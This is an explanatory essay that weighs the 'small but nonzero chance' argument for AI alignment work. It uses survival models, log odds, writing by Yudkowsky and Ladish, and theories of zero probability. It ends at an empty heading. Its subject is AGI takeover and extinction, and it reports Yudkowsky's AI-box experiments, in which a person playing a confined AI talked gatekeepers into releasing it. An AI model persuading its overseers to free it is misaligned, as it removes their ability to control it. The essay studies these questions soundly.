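# The "small but nonzero chance" argument for continuing AI alignment work, and the objections to it

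## What is the "small but nonzero chance" argument?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of what humans can do. OpenAI and other companies are trying to build it. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and effects compatible with human survival and interests, and keeping them compatible as the system learns and changes. Many researchers fear that alignment will be too hard to achieve in time, and that a misaligned AGI could kill everyone or permanently take control from people. A smaller group thinks alignment is impossible and wants to halt AGI development, temporarily or permanently, through law, treaty or voluntary restraint.

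The "small but nonzero chance" argument is a common reply to that smaller group. The argument is roughly that a halt is not going to happen, alignment might work, and the stakes are so high that even a poor chance deserves the effort. This reasoning relies on expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as an action certain to save 100. A small chance of saving 8 billion people can therefore have a higher expected value than a certainty of saving far fewer.

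### The exchange behind the phrase

We know the argument's wording through an opponent, Remmelt Ellen. In December 2022, Ellen posted *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?* on the forum LessWrong, in four pieces copied from one-on-one conversations with AI safety researchers. One researcher was choosing a next career step and had listed the beliefs on which the choice depended, including that progress in AI could not be expected to stop and that coordinating to stop it would take a world government and mass surveillance. The researcher also implicitly believed that people can build an AGI that remains safe in the long term. Ellen listed counterarguments to each belief.

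In one of the lists, he relayed a reply that another researcher kept getting when arguing that AGI safety might be impossible. He had also encountered it a few times himself. People argued that nobody can overcome the capitalist forces that drive research and development, so the best course is to "work tirelessly for the small but nonzero chance that we can successfully align AGI".

Ellen found this strange because it implies that humans, who share bodies, needs and an evolutionary history, would find it harder to coordinate with one another than to build lasting alignment into machines that are alien to them and can modify themselves. In the comments, he agreed that slowing the development of more general AI by more than half in the next few years was highly improbable, but he disputed that this made alignment a better bet than a halt.

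Part of the disagreement may be about words. Some critics, including Ellen, use "AGI" more narrowly than usual, to mean machinery that maintains itself without people, rewriting its code and replacing its hardware indefinitely. If a defender pictures a system that behaves well through its first decade and a critic pictures one that stays safe for all time, they can give very different estimates of "the chance" without disagreeing about any fact.

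### Four premises

The reply that Ellen heard leaves most of its reasoning unsaid. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. The chance that alignment succeeds is above zero.
2. Work on alignment raises that chance.
3. The stakes are large enough for the rise to outweigh what the work costs.
4. No other use of the same effort would do more good.

If all four hold, alignment work should continue. If the chance is zero, the argument fails even if the rest of it is true, which is why Ellen returned to the point in January 2025 in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*: "If alignment is not solvable, then the alignment community is not viable."

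But a chance of success above zero doesn't justify the work unless the work raises that chance. If a patient has a 5% chance of recovery that no treatment can alter, there is no reason to pay for treatment. For someone choosing a career, what matters is how much one more person raises the chance, and a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argued that this is less than the average per person. The estimate under discussion gave alignment researchers as a group a 10% chance of averting disaster, in the scenarios where their work plausibly matters, and divided it by the number of people in the field. The commenter objected that 500 people would probably have a good deal more than half the chance of 1,000, which means the second 500 add less than the first.

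Comparing alignment work with other uses of effort includes asking whether a halt to AGI development is realistic, and people often assert without argument that it isn't. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* (2025), written by someone who had just finished a 12-week course on AI safety, complains that certain circles take AGI's arrival as axiomatic. If its arrival were certain, there would be no reason to consider a halt. If it is only very likely, a halt is another long shot with enormous stakes, which is the kind of effort the argument recommends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long concerned with AGI, takes this route. According to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, it puts the chance of doom at about 99% and campaigns for a shutdown that it knows will probably not come. The expected-value reasoning therefore doesn't favour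 alignment work over pursuing a halt until someone compares their chances of success.

### A defender's version

Ellen reports the argument second-hand, but AE Studio, a for-profit software company that also works on alignment, makes it directly. Its *AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You* recommends neurotechnology, tools for working with the brain's signals, as a way to convey human intentions and ethics to an AGI. The company grants that this may be unlikely to work, but argues that when the risk is existential and its probability substantial, "the expected value of low-probability solutions becomes attractive", especially if few people have explored them. It adds that neurotechnology would take little away from existing safety work because it draws mostly on biology and biomedical engineering.

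The same essay compares two portfolios. A hundred approaches with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), while two approaches with a 20% chance each give 36% (1 − 0.8²). These figures are correct if the approaches succeed or fail independently, but a critic of AGI would reject that assumption. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is impossible and every approach fails. If each approach's overall odds are still 1% or 20%, its odds when alignment is possible must be 4% or 80%. The chance of at least one success is then 24.6% for the hundred approaches and 24% for the two. The larger portfolio loses nearly all its advantage, and a hundred projects presumably cost more than two.

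AE Studio's *Neglect* argues for pursuing an even smaller chance of success. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, who holds that a plan for alignment must get past so many obstacles that it will almost surely fail. The essay describes a hypothetical chain of 1,000 links, each with a 0.5% chance of being unsound. The whole chain has about a 0.66% chance of holding, and AE Studio says a chance of that size "is probably worth pursuing".

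The essay then adds an inspector who misjudges 2% of the links. On average, the inspector catches 4.9 of the 5 bad links but also flags 19.9 of the 995 good ones, so a flagged link is bad just under 20% of the time. The chance that a chain passes inspection with no flagged links is about one in 80 billion, so someone who abandons a plan at the first flagged link will abandon almost every plan.

This is a fair warning against treating the first plausible objection as a refutation. It doesn't support the 0.66% figure, which the example simply assumes. It also does little to answer someone who argues that no chain of any design could hold, because that person isn't inspecting links one at a time.

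### The charge of motivated belief

Forrest Landry, the collaborator whose case for impossibility had persuaded Ellen, attacks the belief in the small chance. In notes that Ellen posted in the discussion of the series, he responds to a commenter who had argued that most people would think even a 1% chance of a technological singularity, a sudden and vast improvement in human prospects, outweighs the risks of AI.

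Landry attributes that belief to marketing and self-interest. Because AGI is futuristic, poorly understood and richly funded, he argues, marketing can persuade even clever people that it "might" bring vast benefits, and investors that they might get their money back ten thousand times over. People are mostly self-interested and want to be on the winning side. They are also selectively rational, and will find respectable arguments for the convenient view that capability development should continue alongside more safety work. He concludes that the "false belief" in "some non-zero small chance" of alignment therefore comes to dominate every other consideration, and that people dismiss the suggestion that any lasting AGI would be incompatible with life on Earth without examining it.

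The commenter replied that Landry had mistaken a difference in goals for irrationality. Judging whether people are acting rationally requires first specifying what they want, the commenter argued, and people who want AI to advance have different goals from Landry. The commenter thought AI progress was probably harmful, but was more hopeful about alignment, estimating a 60% chance of a working solution given 20 to 30 years. When Ellen objected that the commenter had no reasons for this optimism, the commenter agreed and became more pessimistic.

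The reply about goals applies to some of the people Landry criticizes. An investor who would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance at a fortune may be reasoning well from objectionable premises. But the reply doesn't apply to an alignment researcher who wants humanity to survive, because that researcher and Landry have the same goal. They disagree about whether the chance is zero, and neither side's motives can settle that, since a belief can be both profitable and true. Landry's observations about money and prestige are still a reason to discount the unsupported confidence of people who profit from AGI, and to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on their word.

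### The survival model

A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument needs. Let *b* be the chance that somebody builds AGI, and *a* the chance that an AGI, if somebody builds it, is aligned. Humanity survives if nobody builds AGI, which has probability 1 − *b*, or if somebody does and it is aligned, which has probability *ba*. Adding the two gives the chance of survival, *S*:

*S* = (1 − *b*) + *ba* = 1 − *b*(1 − *a*)

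Take *b* = 70% and *a* = 5% as illustrative values. Then *S* = 33.5%, of which 30 points come from the possibility that nobody builds AGI and 3.5 from alignment. If research raises *a* from 5% to 6%, *S* rises to 34.2%. Among 8 billion people, that gain of 0.7 percentage points is 56 million expected lives. Nobody could identify 56 million people who were saved, since in the model everyone lives or everyone dies, but the change in the odds is worth as much as saving 56 million people for certain.

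Even if the work raised *a* by only one in a million, it would save 5,600 expected lives, far more than most people could hope to save in a career. If it raised *a* by one in a trillion, it would save only 0.0056 expected lives. So the argument needs an increase large enough to justify the work, not merely a nonzero one, at least when counting only people alive today.

If *a* is fixed at zero, *S* is 30% and alignment research can't change it. *S* then depends only on *b*, and each percentage point cut from *b* adds one percentage point to the chance of survival.

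### Trying by research and trying by building

"Try anyway" can mean studying how to align AGI or building AGI in the hope that it can be aligned. The reply Ellen heard could mean either, and the model treats the two very differently.

Research that doesn't change *b* improves the odds if it raises *a* by any amount. Building AGI raises *b*, and a higher *b* lowers *S* unless alignment is certain. Suppose a new company's entry into the field raises *b* from 70% to 75%. To keep the chance of survival the same, the company would have to raise *a* from 5% to 11.3%. In the extreme case, a project creates an AGI that nobody else was going to build. With *a* at 5%, that project lowers humanity's chance of survival in this model from 100% to 5%. If its builders then argue that a small chance of escape is worth so much because the danger is so large, they are citing a danger they created themselves,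 whereas researchers are trying to reduce a danger that other people are creating.

Builders answer that somebody will build AGI regardless, so a careful company replaces a careless one, which raises *a* without changing *b*. That may be right in a given case, but only if the company's entry does not speed up the others and the company really is more careful. The small-chance argument does not establish either condition. Building also leaves less room for error than research, where a failed project can be followed by another. MIRI argues, as AE Studio puts it, that the first version of almost anything is flawed and that a flaw in the first AGI could be permanent.

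### What the model leaves out

The model treats a world without AGI as safe, but AE Studio points to the risks of stagnation. A civilisation that stops developing technology may have no defence against an asteroid or a nuclear winter, and given enough time one such event would end the species. The model also leaves out any good an aligned AGI might do beyond keeping people alive, and any outcome between survival and extinction, such as a permanent loss of human autonomy. Its count of 8 billion excludes future generations. It omits timing, though an AGI built in fifty years would leave far more time for research than one built in five.

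It also treats *a* and *b* as independent, but in practice they may be linked. A halt could raise *a* by buying time, and alignment work could raise *b* through capability spillover, in which work meant to make AI safe also makes it more powerful, more useful or quicker to arrive. This worry came up in response to AE Studio's *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach*, a December 2023 agenda listing ten ideas that the company thought had "some reasonable probability of contributing" to a good outcome. One reply, *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, noted that the usual method multiplies a problem's neglectedness, scale and solvability, and proposed adding a factor for uncertainty about whether the work would help or harm.

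The 70% and the 5% are credences, a person's degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has measured them as one might measure the failure rate of a machine part. Two people can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether *a* is 5% or 0%. The research may be worth millions of expected lives if *a* is 5%, but it is worth none if *a* is 0%.

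## How do its defenders say one should act against very long odds?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects nearly every alignment plan to fail, but he doesn't think this is a reason to stop trying. He has written at length about how to work on a problem that looks hopeless without deceiving oneself about the odds. He agrees that a poor chance can be worth pursuing, but his advice is stricter than the small-chance argument because he rejects much of what people might use that argument to justify.

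### Two essays on attempting the impossible

In *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky (2008) separates two meanings of "impossible". Sometimes the word refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms. More often it means "I can't see any way to do that", and he realised that he had only ever used it in this weaker sense. Many of a field's problems seem hopeless to newcomers because they can't see a route to a solution, but a year or two of study can change that. Yudkowsky once ignored the problem of making a superintelligent AI friendly because he thought it obviously impossible. He later reclassified it as extremely difficult, which added greatly to his workload.

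One reader suggested public-key encryption as an example of an "impossible" problem that people solved. It lets someone send a message that an eavesdropper can't decode, even if the eavesdropper sees the coded message and knows how it was encoded. Such examples are a reason not to give up quickly, but they are a biased sample, because people forget most of the problems that were never solved. Another reader, Phil Goetz, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that science began when some philosophers abandoned "impossible" problems for ones they had a chance of solving, and that this eventually solved most of the impossible ones too.

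Yudkowsky also accepts that some things are impossible. Anyone who understands gears can prove that no arrangement of them makes a perpetual motion machine, and he advises against practising on such problems. Ellen and Landry think alignment is one of them, and if they are right, perseverance won't help.

Two days later, Yudkowsky described the state of mind he recommends in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008). His example was a series of experiments in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried, by conversation alone, to persuade another person to let him out. The other person could keep refusing. Yudkowsky won the first two, for stakes of $10 and $20, then won one and lost two when people offered thousands of dollars. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody can check how he did it.

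Yudkowsky argues that someone attempting such a task should intend to succeed without expecting to. A person who intends only to try can meet that goal by brainstorming for five minutes, rejecting every idea and going home, while expecting to succeed may lead someone to seize on a bad plan. He therefore wants people to keep the reasons for failure in mind while they look for a way around them. By this standard, resolving to "work tirelessly" for a small chance isn't enough, because someone can work tirelessly on easier questions and never face the hard one.

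The essay doesn't argue from expected value. Yudkowsky declined to estimate the chance of building a friendly AI, saying any figure would be wildly unstable. He also warned that people can lose, and said they should save this kind of effort for very special occasions.

### What was a joke in "Death With Dignity"

By 2022, Yudkowsky was much gloomier. On April Fools' Day he posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on LessWrong, declaring that humanity won't solve alignment and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. In most of the post, Yudkowsky answers questions from imaginary readers. At the end, one asks whether it is all an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!", then tells the reader to decide which world to live in by figuring out what is true.

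In a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, a MIRI colleague said that the title and this last answer were jokes, but the pessimism and the advice were sincere. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, only five responded, and they estimated the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish says he had heard Yudkowsky make basically all the same points on other days of the year.

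Yudkowsky calls for "death with dignity" and measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so anything that makes survival more likely adds dignity and giving up adds none. He therefore means nearly the opposite of what the phrase suggests, which is a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

He proposed the new goal because people find it hard to stay motivated when even doubling the chance of survival would leave it close to zero. One commenter compared this with other ways of coping. People could learn to work hard without hope, but few manage it. They could persuade themselves that their plan will probably work, but a false belief affects every belief that rests on it and leads to bad decisions. Adopting a goal they can make progress towards does less damage, provided the actions that serve it also serve survival, which depends on how log odds work.

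### Measuring progress in log odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1% chance means odds of 1 to 999. Log odds are the logarithm of this ratio. In base 2 they count doublings, so log odds rise by one bit whenever the odds double. All of these improvements are worth about one bit:

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
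|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 1:499 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 5% to 9.5% | 1:19 to 2:19 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| 99% to 99.5% | 99:1 to 199:1 | 1.01 | 0.5 |

For a population of 8 billion, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% saves 8 million lives in expectation, while raising it from 50% to 66.7% saves about 1.3 billion.

The case for counting bits anyway is that people may agree about them when they agree about little else. One commenter imagined that alignment succeeds if the quality of research passes some threshold, *T*. Suppose the quality that researchers eventually reach is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean *m* and spread *s*. Then:

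chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*m* − *T*)/*s*))

natural log odds of success = (*m* − *T*)/*s*

Work that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log odds, whatever the threshold *T* is. An optimist who thinks *T* is low and a pessimist who thinks it is high will disagree about the chance of success but can agree on how much the work contributed. A different commenter gave the example of a major breakthrough that lowers one person's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first person's estimated chance of survival rises by ten percentage points and Yudkowsky's by one, but the gains in log odds are similar, at 1.2 and 1.0 bits.

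Bits also add up, so if the chance of survival is 0.1%, ten projects worth one bit each will raise it to 50.6%. The first project adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 16.7, but only because of the order in which we count them. Removing any one of the ten would lower the chance to 33.9%. A project is therefore worth only 0.1 points if the other nine fail, but it can be very valuable if they are going to succeed, and log odds are a useful proxy for expected value in that situation.

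### Where log odds and expected value part

Maximising log odds can still lead to bad choices. Another commenter compared a certain 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin toss is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log odds equal those of a 0.32% chance, so someone who maximises average log odds will choose the certain 0.5% and make extinction more likely.

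The same person would sometimes give something up to avoid learning more about the odds. Suppose the overall chance is 0.55% and a study would reveal whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%. Reading the study lowers the expected log odds by 0.8 bits, even though doing so can't hurt anyone and might help people plan.

Yudkowsky answered the commenter with an analogy to gambling. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling the gambler's money and a 49% chance of losing it all has a positive expected return. But a gambler who stakes everything on such bets ten times in a row has only a 0.12% chance of avoiding bankruptcy. Someone who expects more opportunities later should stake only a fraction of their money each time. He argued that people who start with a tiny chance of survival should likewise look for improvements that build on one another. He limits this advice to the short term, writing, "Long-term,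 you play for absolute probabilities."

The commenter replied that anyone who expects to gain those bits should count them already. This seems right, because if ten more bits are almost certain, the chance of survival today is already higher than 0.1%. But a researcher may be unsure whether other people's work will succeed, and then the researcher's own contribution is valuable mostly in the cases where that other work succeeds.

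Log odds can't help if the chance of survival is exactly zero, because they fall without limit as the chance approaches zero and are undefined at zero. When Yudkowsky describes a project that "doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0%", he means chances small enough to round to zero, since doubling a true zero gains nothing. Log odds therefore can't be used against someone who argues that survival is impossible once AGI exists.

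### The case against a convenient assumption

Much of "Death With Dignity" attacks reasoning that is easily mistaken for the small-chance argument. An imaginary reader has a clever scheme that will almost certainly fail, but reasons that if it can't work, everyone will die anyway. The reader concludes that it makes sense to act as if the scheme will work, because all the expected value seems to lie in the worlds where it does.

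Yudkowsky's main reply is that survival would probably come from something turning out better than his model predicts, and from people who were ready to use it because they had kept an accurate picture of their situation. He calls such surprises miracles. The chance that one of them happens is much higher than the chance of the particular miracle that a given scheme needs. In a discussion from late 2021, he gave an example of how to prepare for a miracle without knowing what it will be, which was to assemble trustworthy people who can run sizeable machine-learning projects without publishing the results.

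Yudkowsky also thinks people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. If three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.1%, so a plan that relies on all of them almost certainly doesn't fit the real world. The figure is higher if the assumptions tend to be true together, but it can't exceed 10%. He argues that expected value could justify staking everything on an improbable assumption at most once, and that people who reason this way don't count how many such assumptions they have made.

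He also argues that plans in an unfamiliar field work less often than they seem likely to. He compares alignment to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, where things go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. He says that even a plan that looks certain to succeed in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and that one that looks 40% likely to succeed has no chance. He gives no data for these figures, and the second can't be true of every plan. Taken literally, it would also rule out most alignment research, since few researchers would give their own approach more than a 40% chance. It is more reasonable as a warning to lower optimistic estimates.

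Finally, he writes that his "ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure" and argues that desperate schemes usually do harm. They take money and people from better work, and they damage the reputation of everyone who warns about AI. Lying about the odds to raise money does similar harm, because the people who believed the lie won't be ready to help when real hope appears.

One commenter rejected this restraint, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight and that people should break ethical rules if doing so adds even one in 100,000 to the chance of success. The ideas the commenter floated included giving researchers drugs and letting a colleague control an electrode in the pleasure centres of their brains. Others answered that most people can't judge such tiny effects and are often wrong about whether they help or hurt. The arithmetic supports them. If humanity has a 1% chance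 of survival and a scheme has a one-in-500 risk of eliminating that chance, the expected loss is two in 100,000, twice the promised gain. Few people could tell a one-in-500 risk of backfiring from no risk.

These arguments leave room for researchers to plan for futures other than the one they think most likely. Suppose a pessimist is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the figure is 50%. A project that adds one bit in either case raises the overall chance by about 1.76 percentage points, and 1.67 of those come from the possibility that the pessimist is wrong. It makes sense to consider that possibility when choosing projects, but it would be a mistake to start believing that the higher figure is right, or to ignore what the project would do in the other 90% of cases.

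### Ladish's "play to your outs"

Many readers disliked the language of dying. Ladish thought Yudkowsky had the right strategy but found his description of it depressing, so he borrowed another from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that could still win the game for a player who is losing. A losing player who only tries to limit the damage will almost always still lose, but more slowly. A better player works out which draws could still lead to a win and plays as if one of them is coming. If two of the thirty cards left in the deck would win the game, and the opponent will otherwise win next turn, the player should prepare to draw one of those two, even though the chance is only 6.7%.

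Ladish warns that this doesn't justify betting on an unlikely assumption because it is comfortable. He says anyone who has no outs (ways to still win) should look for some, such as a new alignment strategy or a policy that would buy more time. He distinguishes assuming that a particular scheme will work from working on something that has to go right if humanity is to survive. He expects any successful plan to need several such things to go right, and thinks it legitimate to work on one even if the others will probably fail.

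The arithmetic is the same as for Yudkowsky's multiplying assumptions, but the conclusion is different. If survival requires three independent things with a 10% chance each, the overall chance is 0.1%. Raising one of them to 20% doubles the overall chance to 0.2%, a gain of about one bit. The researcher who does this isn't pretending that the other two will go well, even though the work helps only if they do.

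The main objection is that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, whereas a card player knows what is in the deck. Commenters worried that people who play to the outs they can think of will ruin others they never noticed. Someone convinced that the only hope is to delay AI by any means, for instance, might do something drastic that closes off a less obvious route to safety. Another commenter noted that one out may be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case ordinary good play is usually best. A defender of Ladish's phrase admitted to knowing no outs at present, only some things that outs might require.

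Ladish answers the worry about recklessness by saying that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. That is true, but the people most likely to carry out such a plan are those who have misjudged it. A careful reader would take the same advice from "dignity" and "playing to your outs", but a careless one may not. "Playing to your outs" can suggest an all-or-nothing gamble, while "dignity" at least suggests caution to someone who doesn't know the outs.

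### How much of the simple argument remains

Yudkowsky and Ladish still hold that a low chance of success is no reason to stop. A small improvement can be worth making if others may build on it. But they don't think a plan deserves support merely because its chance of success is above zero. It has to improve the odds in the world as it probably is, after allowing for optimism and for the damage the plan might do.

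AE Studio's neurotechnology proposal could pass this test if the company keeps treating it as a long shot and it really does take little away from other safety work. Building AGI in the hope that it turns out aligned is much less likely to pass, because failure could destroy whatever chance remained.

The defenders' careful version of the argument is also about survival, and alignment research is only one means to it. A treaty that prevented AGI would add dignity too, and MIRI said in 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. This version therefore does not support the claim that people should work on alignment instead of seeking a halt.

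The argument also sets no threshold below which a chance is too small to pursue. One commenter thought it more dignified to spend the remaining years on other things of value than on work one believes to be futile. Counting progress in bits can hide how strong this objection is. Doubling a chance counts as one bit whether the chance starts at 0.1% or at one in a trillion, but doubling a one-in-a-trillion chance saves almost nobody in expectation.

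## Could the chance of success be zero?

If Ellen and Landry are right that alignment is impossible, *a* is zero in the survival model. Many people who favour alignment research would reply that nobody should be that certain. They have a good case against such certainty, but it doesn't follow that an alignment method exists.

### The case against assigning zero

Yudkowsky argued in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (2008) that certainty would require infinitely strong evidence. Suppose someone is 50% confident that alignment is possible, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if it is impossible. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:100, or about 1%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength lowers them to 1:10,000, or about 0.01%, but no finite amount of such evidence would bring them to zero. Yudkowsky therefore proposed not counting 0 and 1 as probabilities, much as mathematicians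 don't count infinity as a real number. He wouldn't assign probability 1 even to a die landing on a number from one to six, because it might land on its edge.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave similar advice and named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". His reason was that Bayes' theorem updates a credence by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the new evidence, so a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley would leave perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind. But the rule exempts statements that are true or false by logic alone, such as 2 + 2 = 4. This exception matters here because alignment might be logically impossible.

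Philosophers use the term "regularity" for the general principle that anything possible has a probability above zero. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out a defence based on betting. Someone with zero credence in a claim should be willing to give away a ticket that obliges them to pay £1 if the claim is true. They can't gain by doing this, and they lose £1 if the claim is true.

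Regularity also has critics. Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, argues that the principle fails on every reasonable meaning of "possible". "Clinton is the number 17" doesn't contradict the laws of logic, yet a sensible person can give it zero credence. The most plausible version covers only live possibilities, roughly those that a person isn't certain are false, but Hájek thinks this fails too. He imagines a dart thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1, which could land on any point. If every point had the same positive probability, however small, enough of them together would add up to more than 1. Each point must therefore have probability zero, although the dart will hit one of them.

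Some philosophers reply that each point has an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than any positive real number. Hájek answers that this only postpones the difficulty. Alexander Pruss proved that if the set of possibilities is larger than the set of available probabilities, regularity fails again.

Hájek also uses the dart to raise a problem for expected value. A ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly ½ has an expected value of zero, the same as no ticket, but he thinks it is better to have the ticket. Similarly, someone with zero credence that alignment will succeed might still have some reason to favor the research if it were free. But the research takes money and people from other work, so someone maximizing expected value would still reject it.

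None of this gives critics of AGI much reason to claim certainty. The dart example relies on infinitely many equally likely outcomes. Someone who thinks they have proved alignment impossible has only one argument, and it may contain a mistake. If the argument has ten steps and they are 99.9% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 1%.

According to a reader's summary, one person who claimed to have a proof that alignment is impossible declined to write it up because people on LessWrong refuse to be 100% certain of anything. But readers who came away only 99% sure would still have good reason to change their plans. Critics can therefore agree that everyone should give alignment some chance of success, and still argue that the chance is very small.

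### Why a credence is not a chance

Squaring the circle means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge, in finitely many steps. People had been trying since antiquity, and a mathematician in 1700 could reasonably have had a 20% credence that somebody would succeed. In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. It was just as impossible in 1700, so the 20% reflected only the mathematician's ignorance, and no amount of work could have raised the real chance above zero.

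"Small but nonzero chance" can mean that people can't be certain alignment is impossible. That is true but a very weak claim, since people in 1700 couldn't be certain that squaring the circle was impossible, and it is. The phrase can also mean that a workable method exists for researchers to find, which is a much stronger claim that nobody has shown to be true.

Formulas that always give a positive answer can't show that the chance of success is above zero. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 failed perpetual motion machines, it gives the next one a 1 in 1,002 chance of working. This isn't evidence that such a machine could work, because the formula assumes that both success and failure are possible.

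Standard probability theory doesn't allow the mathematician's 20%. It represents a claim by the set of possible worlds in which the claim is true, and a logical falsehood is true in none of them, so its set is empty. Adding the empty set to another set leaves that set unchanged, so adding the falsehood's probability must also change nothing, and that probability must be zero. An ideal Bayesian, who sees every logical consequence of the axioms, would have given squaring the circle zero credence in 1700. If alignment is impossible for purely mathematical reasons, an ideal Bayesian would give it zero credence today. If a law of physics makes it impossible, even an ideal Bayesian would first have to learn that law from observation.

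People can't reason like this, so philosophers have looked for theories that suit human reasoners better. Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, works with the scenarios that a particular person hasn't ruled out, and allows some of them to be impossible, perhaps even contradictory. On this approach, a person can reasonably give some credence to something that could never happen.

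*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, most of them at MIRI, addresses the same problem with an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises those probabilities as it computes. The group's shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), compares the probabilities to share prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.

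The requirement, very roughly, is that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If the algorithm kept overpricing false statements of some recognisable kind, a trader could keep selling them for unlimited profit, so the algorithm has to learn the pattern. It often learns the pattern long before it could prove or disprove the individual statements.

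An example from Garrabrant and colleagues shows how this kind of uncertainty differs from ordinary randomness. After a minute's thought, it is reasonable to be 10% confident that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7, because there are ten possible digits. After a day of thinking, that confidence might be 1%, and with unlimited time it falls to zero. If the digit instead comes from a random source such as a ten-sided die, thinking for longer leaves the confidence at 10%.

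Whether alignment is possible is more like an unknown digit of √10 than the roll of a die, because a reasonable person can change their estimate by thinking further, without any new experiment. Someone who has kept the same 5% estimate for years without examining the question therefore has little reason to trust it.

Defenders can fairly reply that decisions have to rest on credences, because people rarely know the chances. If a mathematician in 1700 badly wanted to square the circle and had a 20% credence that it was possible, it would have been rational to spend some time on it, even though the task was impossible. So the critics' distinction doesn't refute the small-chance argument, but defenders still need to justify the size of their credence. The distinction is also a reason to spend part of the effort finding out whether the problem has a solution.

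### Solvable, solved and used

The 5% in the survival model combines at least three different uncertainties. Alignment has to be solvable, someone has to solve it before it is too late, and the people who build AGI have to use the solution:

*a* = (chance it is solvable) × (chance someone solves it in time, if it is solvable) × (chance the builders use the solution, if they have one)

With illustrative values, this is 50% × 20% × 50% = 5%. Research can raise the second factor, and regulation or persuasion can raise the third, but none of them can change whether a solution exists. The first factor is only a credence that one does, and *a* can't exceed it even if the other two factors reach 100%.

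In the next table, the first factor falls while the other two stay at 20% and 50%, and *b*, the chance that somebody builds AGI, stays at 70%. The last column gives the gain if research doubles the second factor to 40%.

| Credence that alignment is solvable | *a* | Chance of survival | Gain from doubling the second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 33.5% | 3.5 points |
| 10% | 1% | 30.7% | 0.7 points |
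| 1% | 0.1% | 30.07% | 0.07 points |
| 0% | 0% | 30% | 0 points |

Among 8 billion people, 0.07 percentage points is still 5.6 million expected lives. So if the research really could double the second factor, a critic can't dismiss it just because they put the chance that the problem is solvable at 1%. But a campaign that lowered *b* from 70% to 69.93% would save about as many people in expectation.

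Two pessimists can also agree on *a* and disagree about whether to continue. One might be sure that a solution exists but think there is a 1% chance of finding it in time. The other might think there is a 1% chance that a solution exists, but that researchers would certainly find it if it did. If the builders would use any solution that was found, both put *a* at 1%, but the first can hope to raise it a long way through faster research, while the second can't raise it at all.

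Yudkowsky is close to the first of these pessimists. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says that none of the difficulties he lists makes alignment impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. He compares this to the history of neural networks, where researchers mostly used a complicated function called the sigmoid for decades before adopting a very simple one that works better.

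Yudkowsky thinks researchers won't have decades. Computing power is widespread and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups will be able to build a dangerous AGI. Researchers also have to succeed on the first critical try. He thinks either the time limit or the lack of retries would threaten humanity by itself. Of the three factors, he rates solvability high and the chance of solving alignment in time very low.

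Yudkowsky's standard for success is lower than many people assume. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But Ellen doubts that the textbook in his example could exist. The example explains his belief about solvability but doesn't support it.

### What the history of impossible problems suggests

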